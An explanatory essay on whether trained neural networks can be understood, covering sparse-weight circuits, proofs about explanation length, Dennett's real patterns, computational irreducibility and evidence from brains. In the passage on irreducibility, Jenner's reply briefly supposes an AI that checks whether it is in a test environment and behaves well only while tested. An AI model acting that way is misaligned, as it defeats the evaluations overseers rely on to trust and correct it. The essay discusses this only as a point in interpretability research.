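Many networks use a function called ReLU, which passes on a unit's weighted sum if it is positive and gives zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, meaning their sums are positive, the network's output is a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. We can therefore rewrite the network as a tree that gives the same output for every input. The tree branches on whether unit 1 is on, then whether unit 2 is on, and so on, and each path ends in one such sum. For 30 units, the tree has up to 2³⁰ paths, or about 1.07 billion.

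The real number of leaves can be far smaller. Take one layer of 30 units that receives only two inputs. We can draw the inputs as points on a sheet of paper, and each unit then has a straight line with "on" to one side and "off" to the other. The first line cuts the sheet into two regions. Each later line can cross all the earlier ones, so the second adds at most two regions, the third at most three, and so on. Thirty lines make at most

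1 + (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 466

distinct regions. The other billion or so combinations of on and off never occur, and a tree with 466 leaves is enough. But the number grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 10 inputs the limit is about 53 million, and with 30 inputs all 2³⁰ combinations can occur.

Suppose someone wants to find the tree directly from examples, for a task with 30 inputs. The network has 961 numbers to set: 30 weights and a constant for each of the 30 units, and another 30 weights and a constant for the output. The full tree has 31 numbers at every leaf, about 33 billion in total. If a learning method treated each leaf separately, it would learn nothing about a leaf until an example landed there, and a million examples would reach fewer than one leaf in a thousand. In the network, each example adjusts weights that affect many leaves at once. Training can therefore find the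 network, and a short script can then write out the tree, but nobody would have found the tree without training the network first.

The critic replied, fairly, that nobody wants this tree. Interpretability researchers want a compact description of the procedure the network follows, and a tree with a billion leaves is harder to understand than 961 weights. The critic added that gradient descent finds the procedure blindly, with a known amount of computation, so people who understood the subject should need fewer steps.

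People might be able to understand a trained network even if they could not have designed it, because gradient descent has information that a programmer lacks. The slope of the loss shows which way to move every weight, whereas changing one character of an ordinary program usually breaks it, and the failure seldom reveals which line to rewrite. This is a large part of why attempts to evolve programs by random mutation achieved so little. The form that is easiest to search is therefore different from the form that is easiest to read. Interpretability could still succeed, since people may recognise a good method in a trained network that they would never have thought of themselves, as grandmasters did when they began pushing the edge pawn as AlphaZero does.

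### How much the failures so far should count

The blogger treated the failure to find any other route as strong evidence, while the critics thought that design might only be slower. A calculation with invented numbers shows what separates them. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the view that people cannot design general intelligence and the view that they can, but more slowly than by learning. If design is impossible, a record as poor as the actual one has a probability of, say, 0.9. (It is less than 1 because hand-written programs might still have done better at vision or translation than they did.) If design is merely slower, a poor record by now is still fairly likely, say 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

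1/1 × 0.9/0.6 = 3/2.

The odds become 3 to 2 in favour of impossibility, so its probability rises from 50% to 60%. Someone who began at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, would end at 3 to 8, or about 27%.

The result depends mostly on the 0.6, the probability that design would have failed so far even if it was possible. If researchers never tried hard to design general intelligence, as Harris's remark about Cyc suggests, that probability should be close to 0.9, and the record is almost no evidence either way. If fifty years of serious work should nearly always have been enough, it might be 0.1, which gives odds of 9 to 1. People who disagree about the record therefore need to discuss how much effort design received and how much it should have needed. The animals add little evidence. If evolution could only have produced networks of neurons, we would see brains whether or not people can design a mind,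 and the ratio is close to 1.

### Do labels make a system clear?

Even if people had designed a general intelligence, they might not have understood it. Wentworth (2022) argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that hand-designed models look clear mainly because their makers label the parts in English. In a well-known diagram from the study of causation, the season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram is easy to follow, but the calculations don't use the words "rain" and "sprinkler" and would run the same way if someone replaced them with random letters. The same kind of mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect a person's sleep.

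A label can also be false. Suppose the value of "rain" comes from a gauge within reach of the sprinkler. The gauge fills up on dry days, the model records rain, and someone could only find the mistake by comparing the variable with the weather. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model with things in the world, and the job is the same whether the part is a variable called "tree" or a unit in a network that seems to respond to trees. He suggested that we might even be lucky that networks succeeded, because their lack of labels makes our ignorance obvious.

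He is right that labels need checking, but in a designed system there is some evidence for them. The engineer who named the variable "rain" also chose to connect it to a rain gauge, and will usually have connected it properly, whereas training involves no such choice.

The number of parts matters as well. A commenter on the essay imagined solving the same problem with a network of N unlabelled numbers and a probability model of M, where M is much smaller. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probability model is easier to understand. The pavement diagram needs only 17 numbers if there are four seasons and everything else is yes or no, and a patient person with weather data could work out what each of its five variables stood for even without labels. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, a person could understand neither. The commenter expected a probability model scaled up to general intelligence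 to have billions of unlabelled parts inferred from data, in which case its builders would have moved from design to learning.

### Large designed systems and modular ones

Some designed systems are large, useful and still fairly clear. A defender of the designed route gave three examples in a related discussion: the Unity game engine, which simulates a physical world; Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light falls on a scene; and GLEAMviz, which models epidemics. No individual understands every line of such a system, but teams maintain and extend it.

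Examples like RenderMan refute the idea that a model clear enough to understand must be too simple to be useful. They are weaker evidence that general intelligence could be built this way, because in each case people already had a good theory of the subject. RenderMan's programmers could draw on the science of optics. The program also starts with a list of objects and calculates a picture, while a robot in a kitchen has to start with a picture and work out the objects, which people have found much harder to write rules for.

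A more modest proposal is to design the overall plan of a system and train the parts. One part, the world model, would predict what happens next, and another, the value function, would score the predicted outcomes. Supporters accept that each part might be as obscure as any other network, but people would know which part to examine. They could inspect or replace the value function without understanding everything the AI has learned about chemistry. Some supporters would also restrict how much information passes between the parts, so that there is less to monitor.

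AlphaZero shows that such combinations can work well, but the division helps less than it seems to. A value function that favors outcomes in which nobody gets hurt has to identify people and injuries in the world model's predictions. To check it, an engineer would need to know how the world model represents them, which is a large part of the original problem. The 2023 essay supports work on modular systems but predicts limits on how far a capable one can be divided.

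### What clarity costs in training

Researchers can also keep the network and change how they train it. They can train two networks on the same material until they do equally well, but force one of them to be simpler inside. This directly tests the claim that only the subject matter makes networks hard to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each unit could affect only a few others. Researchers call an ordinary model, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero, "dense".

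The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a quotation. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units that could still do it with all the others frozen at their average values. They call this set and its connections a circuit. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The subject matter was the same for both, so the difference arose because training had made the dense model more tangled than the tasks required.

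Some of the circuits are simple enough to describe in a sentence or two. In the circuit for quotation marks, one early unit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find where the quotation began, then copies the second unit's value to the end, where it determines which mark the network predicts next.

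Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It takes a signal that marks each opening bracket and averages it over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model treats the list as nested and closes it with two brackets. This method can fail when the list is long. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes it with only one bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a simple list can cause the opposite error, by raising the average so that the model closes the list with two. Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Dense models of similar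 ability also failed on long lists. This explanation does well on the tests set out earlier because it predicted errors nobody had yet seen and showed where the method fails.

Sparse models were clearer, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. The team also struggled to keep models understandable once they had more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and judged that sparse models would probably never be as efficient as dense ones. A post by one of the developers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the extra computation "a terrible cost". A member of the team has since said that the range is pessimistic, because they had hardly tried to make their code efficient, and that a clear model would be valuable for research even if it were a hundred times behind the best.

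*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but also found evidence that the circuits do not match what the full model does. Freezing most of a network changes it, so the remaining units may reach the right answer by a method the full network doesn't use. Gao and colleagues had warned that freezing units was an imperfect test. This problem casts less doubt on their bracket predictions, because the full model also made errors on the long lists.

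Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied what single weights do across all kinds of text rather than on chosen tasks. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, and the researchers tested the best one on new text. To pass, a function had to be true at no more than half of all positions. Restoring the weight only where the function was true had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. One weight, for example, mattered when the current word was "import" or "from".

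In the sparse model from OpenAI, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably. A sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories scored 9.6%, and a dense model with the same architecture and training text scored 1.5%. A dense model called Pythia-70m scored 0.4%. The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they differed in little except sparsity. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the test. Some may have failed only because the functions were based on nearby words and could not express an idea like "this phrase refers to a person". A function that passes also shows only when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

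Several groups are trying to get similar clarity without the same drawbacks by starting from an ordinary dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar attempt on a second task had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes a method that works directly on the dense model's weights.

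These experiments show that networks can differ a great deal in clarity while doing the same job, so the essay's claim about subject matter was too strong. They do less to weaken its practical conclusion, because the clearer networks built so far are small and nobody has found a feasible way to build large ones.

### Could AI write the program?

If the obstacle to designing a mind was the amount of work, AI systems that write code might remove it. One reader of the 2023 essay imagined a version of ChatGPT that skilled programmers had written in tidy Python. It would have a chess engine, an algebra package, a routine for finding rhymes, and a long list of facts, such as "Penguins live in Antarctica". Changing that fact to "Penguins live in Canada" would make penguins appear in the program's poems about Canada. People would take far too long to write all this, so the reader asked whether an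 algorithm could.

AI systems can now do some work of this kind. In 2026 a programmer used one to write part of a replacement for a standard library that handles TIFF image files, along with computer-checkable proofs about the code. Such proofs could make a huge program trustworthy even if nobody had read all of it. But the TIFF format was already defined in writing, and the AI had an existing library to imitate. Code for recognizing a milk jug can't be proved correct in this way, because nobody has written down what makes something a milk jug. An AI that learned to program from human code also may not be able to write a routine to recognize one.

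An AI might instead extract the routine from a network that has already learned it. In the experiment on single weights, a language model did this on a tiny scale by turning weights into Python functions. Nearly all of the functions just check the current word or its neighbours. Tens of thousands of them together would form a program, but a reader would still not know its overall plan.

The names in such a program would also need checking, as Wentworth warned. For one weight in Pythia-70m, the language model produced a function called "technical and structured delimiters". The function only checks whether the current token is one of five punctuation marks, including the comma and the full stop.

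## If no simple rules could do the job, can there be a simple explanation?

Some researchers see the success of learned systems as a reason to expect that nobody will ever explain them. Engineers spent decades looking for rules that would recognise objects in pictures, and networks then learned to do it from examples. If a network's method had a simple description, the engineers could presumably have found it and programmed it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's designers, made this argument in a 2018 interview, saying that if there were any simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago."

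In the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott quoted him and added an argument from size. The weights of the most advanced models fill terabytes, while a person can work with about a paragraph at a time, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would be a billion times smaller than the model. If one existed, they argue, engineers could probably make the model far smaller. A summary would also lose the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones. They direct the argument at attempts to explain networks part by part, and they prefer to study broad patterns of activity.

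### What the rules are made of

There may be a short rule for spotting pedestrians that uses body parts rather than pixels, such as "a head above a torso above two legs, standing upright". Engineers could not program this rule, or the search for a milk jug, because nobody could define a leg or a jug in terms of pixels. A trained network might have features that respond to heads, torsos and legs, and combine them by this rule. Its last step would then have a short description, even if the leg detector took a million weights. Someone who knew only that last step could predict that the network might miss a person whose legs are hidden behind a parked car.

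Hinton's argument also assumes that the network follows a rule good enough to have solved the problem, but an explanation has to describe the network's actual method, including its faults. The bracket circuit described earlier averages a signal over the whole text, which is a poor way to decide how to close a list. A programmer looking for a correct rule would have rejected this one, but it is short and describes what the model does.

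Hinton was answering the question "Why did it think that?", which is about one decision, but his answer was about a rule for every picture. One decision may have a simple cause. Suppose the network reports a pedestrian in an empty hallway. An engineer can cover parts of the picture and run the network again. If the answer changes only when the engineer covers a coat on a hook, the coat caused the mistake, and the engineer didn't need a general rule for pedestrians to find that out.

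### A directory of a million numbers

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from size as if everything in a model needed the same kind of explanation. A telephone directory might list a million people in alphabetical order, each with a seven-digit number the telephone company drew at random. There are ten million possible numbers, so each one takes a little over 23 bits to store, and the million in the directory take about 23 million bits, or 2.9 megabytes. Because the numbers are random, no method can store them in less space.

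A program that looks up numbers in this directory uses a very short procedure. It compares the name in the middle of the list with the target name. If the target comes earlier in the alphabet, the program discards the second half of the list, and if it comes later, the first half. It repeats this with what is left until it finds the name or runs out of entries. Each round halves the list, so 20 rounds are always enough for a million names.

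Anyone who knows the procedure can predict how long a search will take. They can also predict that if a clerk files Adams under M, the program will report that Adams is not listed, because it will never look under M. They cannot predict anyone's number, but they know where to find it. So the program has a short, useful explanation, yet engineers could not make it much smaller than 2.9 megabytes without losing numbers. A short explanation of how a model works therefore doesn't imply that a much smaller model could do the same job.

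The directory also counts against a pessimistic prediction about advanced systems. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges argues that if training removed all waste from a system, the only correct explanation of anything it did would be the whole system. The random numbers contain no waste, but the lookup procedure is still easy to explain.

Some large tables do follow a short rule. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 also has a million entries, but anyone who can add can reproduce it. Gyges points out that a language model could not memorise every possible sum, so one that adds reliably must have learned some way of adding. Researchers have found evidence that some models represent numbers as positions on a circle or helix and add by rotation. On a dial marked 0 to 9, for example, a turn of 8 steps from 0 followed by a turn of 7 ends at 5, the last digit of 15.

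A language model presumably contains a great many arbitrary facts, like those in the directory, and some general procedures, like addition. The size of its weights file does not show how much of each it contains. The comparison with a directory may also understate the difficulty, because a directory's entries are separate from the procedure that reads them. In a network, the same weights may both store facts and carry out procedures, which could make the procedures hard to describe separately.

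### Proofs that an exact explanation must be long

Two recent papers turn the argument from size into mathematics. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex task, good performance, an explanation that people can understand, and complete faithfulness. An explanation is completely faithful in their sense if someone could use it to calculate, for any input, how likely the AI is to give each possible output. They do not try to define what people can understand. They assume only that an explanation must be short for people to understand it, and prove that a completely faithful one cannot be. Leaving out some small terms, their result is

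length of explanation + average surprise ≥ average complexity of the right answer.

Surprise measures how badly the AI predicts the right answer. It is zero bits if the AI was certain of that answer, 1 bit if the AI gave it a probability of one half, and 10 bits for a probability of about one in a thousand. The complexity of an answer, known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation can be used to compress answers. Someone who knows how likely each answer is can give the likely ones short codes. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the answer, and this program cannot be shorter than the shortest one.

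If someone asks the directory program for all million numbers at once, the right answer has a complexity of about 23 million bits. If the program always answers correctly, its surprise is zero, so a completely faithful explanation needs about as many bits. The description of the lookup procedure can be much shorter only because nobody can work out the numbers from it. Suzuki and Wang conclude from their proof that researchers should explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

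Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a similar result. If an explanation is shorter than the shortest program that behaves exactly like the model, it must be wrong about the model for at least one input. Otherwise the explanation would itself be a shorter program with the same behaviour. The proof doesn't show whether the explanation is wrong for half of all inputs or for one in a trillion, so Rao measures average error and worst-case error separately. He also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to cover a limited range of inputs.

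Rao's results also show why the number of inputs matters. If all we know about a model is that its output changes gradually as its inputs change, we could describe it by recording its output for every combination of ten settings of each input. This takes 100 entries for two inputs and 10 billion for ten, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels, each of which is an input. A model with more structure may have a far shorter description.

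Neither proof shows that a terabyte of weights needs a terabyte of description, because both concern the shortest possible program, and a weights file may be much longer than that. AlphaZero, which learned from the rules of the game alone, is an extreme case. Its training code and the starting value of its random-number generator would fit in a small file, and anyone who could repeat the run exactly would recover every weight. In principle, that file is a short, exact description of the network. But producing the network from it means repeating the whole training run, and reading it would not teach anyone how the network judges a position. A similar description of a language model would have to include its enormous training text.

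### When is an inexact description true?

A short explanation of a large model will usually be inexact. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered when such a description picks out something real. One of his examples is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, in which each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a fault changes nine of the dots, the sender can describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any of the 900 dots, so the list takes 90 bits and the whole message is still far shorter than 900 bits.

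Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the complete list of dots, whether or not anyone has found that description. If random faults change half the dots in a picture of five bars, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is no shorter than listing every dot, so the bars are no longer a real pattern. When a pattern is real, people can choose how much of the noise to report. They can list every exception, or say "five bars with 1% noise", or just say "five bars".

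Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on switches on or stays on, and every other cell switches off or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid.

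Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. To find out where it will be after 400 ticks, we could apply the rule to every cell of a 200-by-200 grid 400 times, which takes 16 million steps. Or we could divide 400 by 4 and move the glider 100 cells along the diagonal. The shortcut works only if nothing gets in the way, such as an eater, an arrangement that destroys a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself.

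Because gliders can carry signals, someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer on the grid, using about ten trillion cells. Anyone who knew what it was could guess its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who didn't know it was playing chess would probably see only a haze of dots. Dennett argues that the chess description would be true and extremely useful even without any reference to cells.

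The chess example shows that a short high-level description can be true of a vast system, but not that every vast system has one. Someone built that system to play chess, so there was certainly a pattern to find. Nobody decided in advance what pattern a language model would learn in training, so researchers have to guess what it might be and then test the guess.

### The cases a short description leaves out

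Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works harder for each prediction. Both can get rich, since Jones has time to place more bets. According to Dennett, the choice between their methods depends partly on how dangerous errors are.

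The edge-case argument is strongest here. If a network makes a million decisions a day, a short rule that correctly predicts 99.9% of them is still wrong about a thousand. This hardly matters if the network recommends films, but if it controls cars, the thousand might include every case involving a child in an unusual costume. Someone who wants the network to fail will also search for such cases, so they may come up more often than in testing. A good explanation could even make people careless. Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University whom Hendrycks and Hiscott quote, warned that people who look for explanations tend to search for general patterns and may overlook the exceptions.

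But a short description can sometimes predict the edge cases. The lookup procedure predicts what happens to a misfiled name, and the account of the bracket circuit predicted errors in long lists before anyone had seen them, because these failures follow from the general method. The weights may also contain separate special cases that cause other failures, which a description of the general method will not reveal.

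Dennett also argued that two people could interpret the same person's beliefs and desires differently, each make good predictions for years, and still disagree about a matter of life and death. Even if one of them turned out to be right, the other might do better in the next serious case. So when two short explanations of an AI both have good records, researchers may not be able to tell from those records which to trust in a rare emergency. They might have to look inside the system to decide.

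### Systems that we can predict only by running them

In some systems, there is no faster way to predict the result than to carry out every step, even if you know all the rules. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls this computational irreducibility. By contrast, astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working out its position on every day in between.

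*The limited upside of interpretability* (Park, 2022) argues that advanced AI systems will probably be irreducible in complex environments, as ecosystems seem to be. If so, the most efficient way to find out what an AI will do in a given environment is to run it there, and studying its weights offers no shortcut. Park allowed that simplified models can still make reliable but limited predictions about irreducible systems. One example is Ronald Fisher's argument that most species should produce males and females in equal numbers. If males are rarer, each male has more offspring on average, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren and the numbers even out. This argument predicts the sex ratio without following individual animals, but it predicts little else about the species.

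Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, replied that limited predictions may be the ones we need. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. An engineer might discover that an AI checks whether it is still in a test environment, and that changing the result of this check makes it behave very differently. The engineer would have learned something important without predicting any particular action. Jenner also pointed out that an AI that behaves well only while people are testing it would pass trial runs.

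Park answered that researchers would need a lot of luck to find such facts quickly. Another commenter objected that "irreducible" is too crude a label. The commenter argued that every science except fundamental physics uses simplified models, which work well in chemistry and badly in ecology. Nobody yet knows whether the study of networks will resemble chemistry or ecology.

Physicists have tested the idea behind Jenner's reply on much simpler systems. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied rows of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three states can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. For each rule, they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new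 rule that predicted the block values without tracking the individual cells. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

In their best example, the original rule, number 146, produces patterns that look random. They grouped the cells in threes and counted a block as on only if all three cells were on. A very simple rule then predicts the blocks: a block will be on at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are on now. A solid stretch of five blocks (15 cells) therefore shrinks to three blocks, then to one, and then disappears. Each step covers three ticks of the original system. The simple rule always predicts solid stretches correctly, but it leaves out all the smaller patterns around them.

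Israeli and Goldenfeld had less success with Rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is the only one of the 256 rules they considered proven to be irreducible. The only simple prediction they found for it was that the sequence off-on-off-on-off can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. This holds for every starting row, so even an irreducible system can have a prediction with no exceptions, though few people would need this one. They found no summary for the remaining 16 rules and did not know whether a longer search would have found one.

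The physicists' results support Jenner's claim that limited predictions can still be possible for irreducible systems, but also show that those predictions may not answer the question we care about. The physicists applied their conclusion only to systems that follow very simple rules, whereas a trained network has billions of different weights.

### Intelligence in general and one language model in particular

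Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks intelligence can be understood but doubts that current language models have short, complete explanations. It gives its reasons in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The first reason is that people have often declared a subject beyond science shortly before scientists explained it. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought that living things depended on a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. The second is that intelligence shows regularities. Bees build hives but cannot build dams, whereas the kind of brain that evolved to make stone axes later designed nuclear reactors. If every task needed its own principles, people would have needed a new brain area to design reactors. MIRI also argues that people's behaviour is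 too regular to be random, and that researchers have already made some progress. For example, information theory makes precise the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, and programmers understand every principle behind Deep Blue.

MIRI grants that ChatGPT may be much harder to understand. The machinery behind one of its habits might occur in a thousand places. A researcher who found one of them would have a true explanation of part of the habit, but could switch off the machinery there and see almost no change. MIRI's essay compares this to a log fire. People may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float off to the west, but they understand what fire is and can control it. MIRI sees the messiness of language models as a reason not to turn them into superintelligence, and thinks a mature science of intelligence could one day give people a safer way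 to build AI.

The historical argument is weaker than it sounds because it relies on mysteries that scientists later solved. Some limits have turned out to be permanent, such as Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop. The regularities are better evidence, but mostly about how intelligence arises. A brain that can learn many tasks may have a simple way of learning and still end up full of special cases. Gradient descent, for example, is one short formula that trains networks to play Go and to translate French. MIRI's two claims are therefore compatible, and the one about intelligence in general offers little reassurance to someone who has to check a particular model.

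### How much of the pessimism survives?

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that nobody will find a short, complete and exact explanation of a model that has stored a great many unrelated facts, and the proofs support them. They are also right that a short explanation that is accurate on average cannot guarantee safety in rare cases.

But their one-kilobyte limit applies only to what a person can think about at once. People could write down and consult much more. Suppose a model had a million separate behaviours and researchers could explain each in a one-kilobyte paragraph. The explanations would total a gigabyte, which is a thousandth the size of a terabyte of weights but still far too long for anyone to read in full. Someone who wanted to know how the model closes a list of brackets could read only the paragraph about that.

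Such a collection would help only if the behaviours were separate enough to explain one at a time. If the model's handling of brackets depended on a thousand other behaviours, the reader would need a thousand more paragraphs to understand it. We can't infer from Hinton's argument which case to expect, because the failure to write rules by hand shows that the task was hard to program, not how training divided up the work.

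## What does the human brain show?

People cite the brain as evidence for two claims. The first is that intelligence doesn't need a designer who understands it. The brain shows this directly, because people are intelligent and nobody designed them. The second is that a system of many learned connections can have a useful high-level description, and here the evidence is mixed. People predict one another every day from their beliefs and plans, but neuroscientists can seldom explain how neurons produce these, and genes as well as learning shape a brain's wiring.

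### How evolution produced cleverer animals

Comparing species is useful because it shows what changed as some animals became cleverer, although evolution's methods may not be the only ones that work, as critics of the 2023 essay pointed out. Brains would give little support to connectionism if evolution had added a separate mechanism for every new ability, and more support if it mostly added more of the same tissue.

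Birds make a good comparison because their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of its tests. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs nearly 400.

A raven's brain has more neurons than its weight suggests. *Bird brains* describes a count by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found that songbirds (a group that includes ravens) and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. The birds also had a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* extended the comparison to 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. Birds and mammals had independently evolved larger brains and more neurons, packed more densely. According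 to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, bird species that innovate more tend to have more neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex.

The layout of the brain can also differ. A mammal's cortex has layers, whereas a crow's pallium consists mainly of dense clusters of neurons, although *NSF Workshop Report* notes some layers and column-like circuits in the pallium's sensory areas. So a brain can support this kind of intelligence without a mammal's cortex.

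But the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to intelligence. An elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) dispute a claim, based on an estimate of its neurons, that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had the intelligence of a primate. They point out that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, and that some small-brained fish have abilities comparable to those of primates. Evolution has also enlarged particular circuits. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes a relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum that expanded in parrots but not in other birds. Comparing species therefore suggests that more neurons help if they are arranged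 in the right way.

### How uniform is the cortex?

If every part of the cortex learned in the same way and could take on any job, a short description of the learning might cover most of human intelligence. The 2023 essay leaned towards this view, arguing that cleverer animals have more general-purpose tissue. A commenter who had studied the brain for years thought the essay exaggerated how flexible the cortex is. The prefrontal cortex is important for planning, and the commenter expected that if a surgeon could replace half of an infant's prefrontal cortex with extra visual cortex, the child would see superbly but plan badly, because the new tissue would not take over planning.

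The commenter's reason was the layout of the long fibres. If a neuron were the size of a house in San Diego, its output fibre could end in Manhattan. Learning might move the end of the fibre by a few buildings, but not to Washington. When people partly recover from a stroke, neurons around the edge of the damage account for much of the recovery, and even they don't move their connections far. Another reader replied that an artificial network also has fixed connections and changes only their strengths, yet it can learn very different tasks. Both points can be true, because fixed wiring limits what information reaches a region, but the region may still learn many things from it.

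Experiments have not settled the dispute. Mriganka Sur's laboratory rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read Braille. But Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed ten famous cases of this kind in 2023 and argued that these brain regions were using abilities they already had in a weaker form, rather than acquiring new ones.

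Reading shows how wiring and learning can combine. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution has not had time to produce a brain area for it. Yet the area that responds most strongly to written words is in nearly the same place in most readers. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections in the first scan predicted where each child's word area would later appear.

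### How much of the wiring do genes set?

Genes cannot specify every connection in a human brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which carries 2 bits, so it holds roughly 750 megabytes. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, put the number of adjustable connections in the brain at more than 100 trillion. It takes 37 bits to pick out one of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so a list that gave only the target of each connection would need

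100 trillion × 37 bits ≈ 460 terabytes.

This is about 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genes must therefore work through general rules, for example that cells of one type grow towards a certain chemical. These rules set much of the long-range wiring, while experience and chance determine most of the detail.

Evolution found these rules without any understanding, so the inborn wiring is as good an argument against the need for a designer as the learned connections are. But the inborn wiring also makes the brain a weaker guide to whether people can explain a trained network. Instructions that must fit into 750 megabytes tend to produce repeated, orderly structures, whereas gradient descent can set each of a billion weights separately. The commenter thought brains were easier to explain for this reason. The substantia nigra, a small cluster of cells deep in the brain, does much the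 same job in the same place in everyone, and even in other species. In two networks trained from different random weights, the same function may end up in different places.

### Predicting people without looking inside them

If a friend has promised to meet you off the six o'clock train, you can predict that she will be at the station at six, and that she will come at seven if you tell her the train is an hour late. You need to know only what she wants and believes. MIRI makes this point in its online material for If Anyone Builds It, claiming that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of brains can. It also mentions patients with amnesia who repeatedly tell the same joke, word for word. Some stable process in their brains must produce the joke, but its stability doesn't show that it has a short description.

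Everyday psychology does well on most of the tests set out earlier. It is short, it covers new cases, and it predicts what people will do when someone gives them new information. It is less reliable about causes. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to pick the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave the pair's position as a reason. They talked about the quality of the fabric. So a description that predicts people well can still be wrong about why they acted. Philosophers also disagree about whether beliefs are real parts of a brain or only a convenient way to describe it.

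### Dopamine and learning from surprise

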